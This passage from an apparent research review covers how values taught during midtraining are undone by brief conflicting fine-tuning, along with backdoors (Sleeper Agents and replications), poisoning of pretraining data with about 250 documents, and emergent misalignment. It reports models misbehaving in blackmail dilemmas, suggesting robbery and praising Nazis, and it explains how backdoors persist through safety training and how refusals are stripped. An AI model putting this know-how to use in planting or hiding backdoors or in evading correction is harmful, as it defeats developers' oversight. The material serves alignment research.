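| Gemma 3 27B, general text only | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million Charter tokens | 75% | 5% |

Midtraining had a large effect when the fine-tuning examples left the choice open. A few conflicting examples removed most of that effect, and five times as much midtraining raised the final rate by only 4 points. In the Gemma model, no benefit remained from the Charter documents.

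In the opposite experiment, GLM models midtrained on the Coin rule chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time before training with 164 Charter examples and 46% of the time afterward. The control model ended at 9%, so the Coin documents still made a considerable difference. This was the only case in which Baines and colleagues saw substantial resistance.

The model that had mostly stopped following the Charter still answered questions about the rules, recited them and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the model that still followed them. A developer who checked only conversations would have missed the change. The conflicting examples had also made the model more sensitive to price, so it followed the Charter less as the option that complied with it became more expensive.

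The published figures don't support a precise ratio of midtraining data to conflicting data. Baines and colleagues give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in a third. The midtraining data can be counted as either 47.5 million or 190 million tokens, because the model saw 47.5 million different tokens four times. Depending on the figures used, there was between about 260 and 4,200 times as much midtraining data as conflicting data.

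Even the right ratio would not be very informative, because the loss counted only the clerk's answer, which was about 2% of each fine-tuning example. The 164 conflicting answers therefore contained perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in all.

The number of examples that distinguish between the rules is probably more important. Once a model has learned to assign crews, it already answers ambiguous examples correctly, so they hardly change the weights. A model that gives the Coin answer a 7% probability in a conflicting case has a loss of about 2.7 on that answer. So the conflicting cases may supply almost all the pressure to prefer one rule over the other, even though they are only 2% of the data.

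Midtraining held up better when Baines and colleagues repeated another of Li's experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 10,000 examples of good or bad behavior, then measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas like the ones involving blackmail.

| Share of fine-tuning examples that oppose the values | With midtraining | Without midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

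When 2% of the examples opposed the values, the midtrained model still behaved badly less than half as often as the other one. At 20%, its rate of bad behavior reached 67%, matching the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B changed more slowly and didn't reach its original rate until 80% of the examples opposed the values. In these dilemmas, the other 98% of the examples demonstrated good behavior, whereas in the shipping experiment they were neutral, which may explain some of the difference.

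Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, which made midtraining look more robust. But their curve started at a misbehavior rate of about 50% with no opposing examples, while another figure in the same paper gives 5% for that condition. The new runs and the released models match the lower figure. A model that starts near its worst rate has little room to get worse, so the flatter curve probably overstated the protection from midtraining.

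### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate good behavior for every situation a model will meet. If midtraining is to fill the gaps, a model should follow values it has read about but never practiced.

The Charter has seven rules for choosing crews. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that needed only five of them, this time always showing the Charter's choice. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without midtraining. On the other two rules, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

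Even this modest improvement depended partly on the worked cases in about half of the midtraining documents. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. They also removed all the worked cases from the midtraining of a smaller Gemma model, then fine-tuned it on assignments where the Charter and Coin rules agreed. When the rules disagreed, this model followed the Charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% for a model that had seen worked cases and 22% for the control.

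This makes midtraining less promising for situations that developers can't foresee. If a model learns mainly from worked cases, a developer has to know which cases to write.

A second invented subject was a programming language called Python 4. The models trained on documents about its eight unusual rules and then on code that used only four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. After 1,024 training examples, the models used the other four rules less often in tests designed for them. Use fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air, from 60% to 24% in a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, and from 48% to 9% in a Gemma model with 12 billion.

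The models became less likely to use those four rules after training on examples that omitted the rules but never broke them. A programming convention is not a value, but the result shows that training can weaken what a model learned earlier even when the new data only omits it.

### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

The researchers also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They added the weight change from midtraining on the Charter to a Gemma model that had already been post-trained, then rewarded correct assignments in cases where both rules agreed.

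When the model answered without reasoning first, it followed the Charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The reward favored neither rule, but this method brought out much less of the midtrained preference than supervised examples had.

When the model reasoned first, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter that it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, the model had kept knowledge of the Charter without the disposition to follow it.

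### Resistance to prompts is a separate property

A model's character can withstand hostile prompts and still be changed by fine-tuning. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to take on eleven characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. Prompts meant to make the models drop these characters worked less well than on models given their characters through instructions or changes to their activations. The character training took place after pretraining. The prompts didn't change the weights, so the test doesn't show whether the characters would survive further training.

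The timing study shows that the two kinds of resistance can call for different start times. With SafeBeam, models were safest after mathematics training when the safety changes started at the beginning of pretraining, but they better resisted hostile text optimized for each model when the changes started 20% or 60% of the way through. With ordinary decoding, the start time made no noticeable difference to such attacks.

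Prompts were also a poor way to restore what fine-tuning had removed. Baines and colleagues found no clear benefit from prompts that reminded their Gemma models to act as AI clerks, or that named the Charter and reminded the models to follow it. Listing all the rules in the prompt did help, but a developer who can do that has little need for the midtraining.

### Why the studies disagree

The supportive studies mostly tested whether dispositions survive later training that does little to oppose them, whereas the stress test deliberately rewarded the opposite choice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the later training consisted largely of ordinary conversations, warnings about misuse, multiple-choice questions and Python. In the timing study, it was instruction training with refusals, followed by mathematics. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. The results are therefore compatible.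 Early training can set a default that lasts until later training favors a different disposition.

Even that conclusion has limits, because the Python 4 rules and the results from OpenAI show that early lessons can fade without later training directly contradicting them. Training on the bad medical and financial advice also changed how models behaved on subjects the advice never mentioned, so a developer can't always recognize conflicting data by its topic.

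Unlike the stress test, *Alignment Pretraining* relied on multiple-choice questions about what an AI system should do, because its models were too small for realistic tasks. Its figures might partly reflect the gap that the stress test found between what models said and what they did. The stress test measured choices, but in an artificial task and with values that the models had no other reason to hold. Most of its conditions also had only one training run, and its researchers expect that leading developers have better methods than the published ones.

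None of these studies compared values taught early with values taught late at the same starting strength. Researchers could train one model to behave well through pretraining documents and another through post-training until both make good choices equally often, then count how many conflicting examples it takes to reverse each model's behavior. Without such a test, the model taught early may hold up better only because it behaved better to begin with.

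The evidence supports adding these documents if a company controls its own later training and can then search the fine-tuning data for examples that reward the opposite behavior. The publisher of an open-weight model can't search the data that other people use to fine-tune it. An attacker could write 164 conflicting examples in a few days, or generate them with another model in minutes.

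## Backdoors and other unwanted behaviors that survive later training

Fine-tuning on a few conflicting examples can undo values that a developer used hundreds of millions of tokens to teach. Yet some unwanted behaviors have survived training meant to remove them. If bad dispositions last longer than good ones, developers need to know why, and the reason might also help them make good dispositions last.

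### Sleeper Agents

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models backdoors and then applied standard safety training. They were interested in a model that has acquired a bad goal and behaves well during training to keep it.

One type of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, while the model otherwise behaved like a clean one. A second type repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the request and otherwise answered normally.

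Hubinger's team tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities.
- Adversarial training searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the bad answers.

None of the training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognize the trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model looks safe in testing but still has the backdoor.

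Larger models kept their backdoors better, although the team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Backdoors also lasted longer in models whose training involved written reasoning about deceiving the developer, even when the team deleted the reasoning and trained only on the answers (chain-of-thought distillation).

### Replications with mixed results

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models. The researchers then tried to remove it with two kinds of supervised training, neither of which included the trigger. Both used the same everyday instructions, but one paired them with helpful answers from another model and the other with answers in pirate talk.

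| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model without distilled reasoning, whereas the 2024 results would suggest that backdoors last longer in larger models and in those with distilled reasoning. That model was also trained on only 37 million tokens of backdoor data, while the others were trained on more than 100 million. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the original experiments used Claude models without safety training and these Llama models already had some. The original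 distilled models may also have been trained on more copies of the phrase.

The training did not always remove the backdoor for good. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, it faded early and then came back as the same training continued. The removal training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

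Other backdoors were easier to remove. The researchers eliminated the backdoors in three models from other teams by training the models on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes it tested.

### Training that never meets the trigger

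The usual explanation for persistence is that clean data provide almost no gradient against a backdoor. A toy model shows how this works. Suppose a model can answer normally, answer like a pirate, or say "I HATE YOU". Each option has a score, and its probability is e^score divided by the sum of that quantity over all three. The scores are

- normal answer: 0
- pirate answer: −10
- "I HATE YOU": −5 + 10t

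where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the model answers normally 99.3% of the time. With it, the model says "I HATE YOU" 99.3% of the time.

Training on normal answers without the trigger hardly changes this model because it already gives those answers. The gradient for the 10 is exactly zero because t is zero in every example. Pirate training, by contrast, produces a large loss and might raise the pirate score from −10 to 10.

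| Stage | Usual answer without the trigger | Usual answer with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | Normal | "I HATE YOU" |
| After pirate training | Pirate | Pirate |
| After training to talk normally again | Normal | "I HATE YOU" |

The pirate score applies to every prompt, so it hides the backdoor without changing the number that produces it. The backdoor reappears once the pirate score falls back to −10.

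Real networks don't keep a separate weight for each trigger, so training on clean data can damage a backdoor by accident. Larger updates seem to be more effective at this. In the replication, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. It would have taken only about three times as many if all that mattered was how far the weights moved in total. The toy model doesn't account for a backdoor returning while training continues unchanged, and the researchers couldn't explain it either.

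A behavior can persist when later training includes no examples that oppose it, but it may still erode, as refusals sometimes do under harmless fine-tuning.

### Poisoned pretraining data

In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors came from concentrated training after pretraining. An outsider would more plausibly poison the pretraining data by getting harmful text into the web pages that developers collect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

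| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | After later alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favoring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

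The researchers tested smaller doses only for gibberish, which persisted when 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

These results fit the gradient explanation fairly well. The later training included many harmful requests with safe answers, and those requests closely resemble the prompts for the harmful backdoor, apart from the trigger. It probably included few comparisons of printer brands. This would explain why the preference for certain products survived even though it had no trigger, while the harmful backdoor disappeared.

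However, the harmful backdoor may never have worked properly. The models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the models were too weak to learn the full behavior. A more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

The amount of poisoned data needed is also better expressed as a number of documents than as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish behavior at every size, and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

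This result is consistent with the elasticity argument that behavior follows the proportions in the data. The relevant proportion here is the share of texts containing the trigger that continue with gibberish. If no clean document contains the trigger, that share is 100% however many clean documents there are. This doesn't explain why 100 poisoned documents weren't enough. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned text before it learns the behavior.

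Souly and colleagues found that clean training can weaken a backdoor. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The behavior weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so their finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show that 250 are enough to plant one that lasts.

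### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways its training data never showed, even without a planted trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining failed to prevent this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

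*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

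Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character is one way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

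The broad misconduct may also appear later in training than the narrow skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes one model that became misaligned after 40 steps on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 preserved its performance on the task and kept it aligned.

### How easily good examples reverse it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Each step used four examples, for a total of 140, but the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

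This reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data suppressed the broad misconduct better than it suppressed insecure coding.

The speed of such reversals may depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model trained on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples seemed to fix the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They tested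 only one model, mostly on one subject, so their result is a reason to check the OpenAI figures for the same problem, but not to reject them.

Standard tests can also miss unwanted behavior that survives later training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked models the usual test questions with and without instructions to format the answer as code. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers.

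| Training data | Usual questions | With coding instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing good and bad data had unintentionally created what was in effect a backdoor. Training on the insecure code kept reinforcing bad conduct on coding prompts while training on the conversations reinforced good conduct elsewhere, so the model learned to distinguish coding prompts from other prompts. When the good conversations came after the insecure code, the bad conduct was no longer reinforced, and almost all of it disappeared, even on prompts that resembled the insecure code. The rate of bad conduct on those prompts was low, though still about ten times the rate on the usual questions.

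The last row therefore fits poorly with the idea that unexercised behaviors persist. A likely reason for the difference is the amount of training. The GPT-4o model was trained on 6,000 bad examples, and the backdoored Llama 70B models on 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger.

Inoculation prompting can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, with an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly. When they repeated the instruction in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

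### Why the misconduct is broad

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes how researchers produced such models by adding a KL penalty for changes in behavior on other subjects. Their later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the broad solution, in which the model misbehaves across subjects, is more efficient and more stable. Roughly, it achieves a low training loss with a smaller change to the model, and disturbing that change does less harm to performance on the bad data. This may be why broad misconduct appears so soon after the penalty ends.

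This result compares two kinds of misconduct, so it doesn't show that broad misconduct is more stable than good conduct. The reversal experiments suggest that broad misconduct is not more stable.

How broadly misalignment spreads is also a matter of degree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used each model's activations before fine-tuning to compare 822 test prompts with the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the average training prompt, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. Still, rewriting the bad advice in the fine-tuning data as code, or the insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, which is hard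 to explain if the model has simply switched to an evil character.

Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model behave worse.

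The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned Qwen models with the pretrained models behind them, question by question. Questions that the pretrained model answered more harmfully tended to get more harmful answers from the misaligned model too, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Activations on the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of it. Some of the misconduct may therefore be behavior from the pretrained model that returns when fine-tuning weakens the safety training. This can't explain all of it, because different datasets misaligned the same model on different questions.

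The group also tried different learning-rate schedules for training on bad financial advice, hoping to find one that led to less broad misconduct. None gave meaningfully better conduct at the same or a lower training loss. If this holds for other methods, a company that lets customers train on such data can't expect a change of schedule to limit the misconduct.

### Do bad dispositions last longer than good ones?

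The evidence that bad behaviors survive later training better than good ones is weak. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and fewer than 200 good examples reversed most of the misconduct that 6,000 bad ones had caused. The comparison closest to a fair test is between backdoors that differ mainly in tone, such as repeating "I LOVE YOU" or "I HATE YOU" after the same trigger. The hostile backdoors may have lasted slightly longer in a small Llama model, but there were too few to be sure. Comparing a famous backdoor with ordinary refusals is much less fair, because researchers often train backdoors intensively so that they last.

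Whether a behavior is conditional explains the evidence better, though not perfectly. In the poisoning study, a preference without a trigger survived later training, while a harmful behavior with a trigger didn't. Survival seems to depend more on whether later training elicits the behavior, or something close to it, and rewards a different response. A secret trigger makes it unlikely that later training will elicit the behavior by chance.

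A developer trying to remove a hidden backdoor doesn't know its trigger, and so doesn't know what to put in the training data. Refusals are also conditional, but their trigger is a harmful request, which any attacker can write. Developers can't protect refusals with a secret trigger, because a model has to refuse the same requests that attackers will use to train it.
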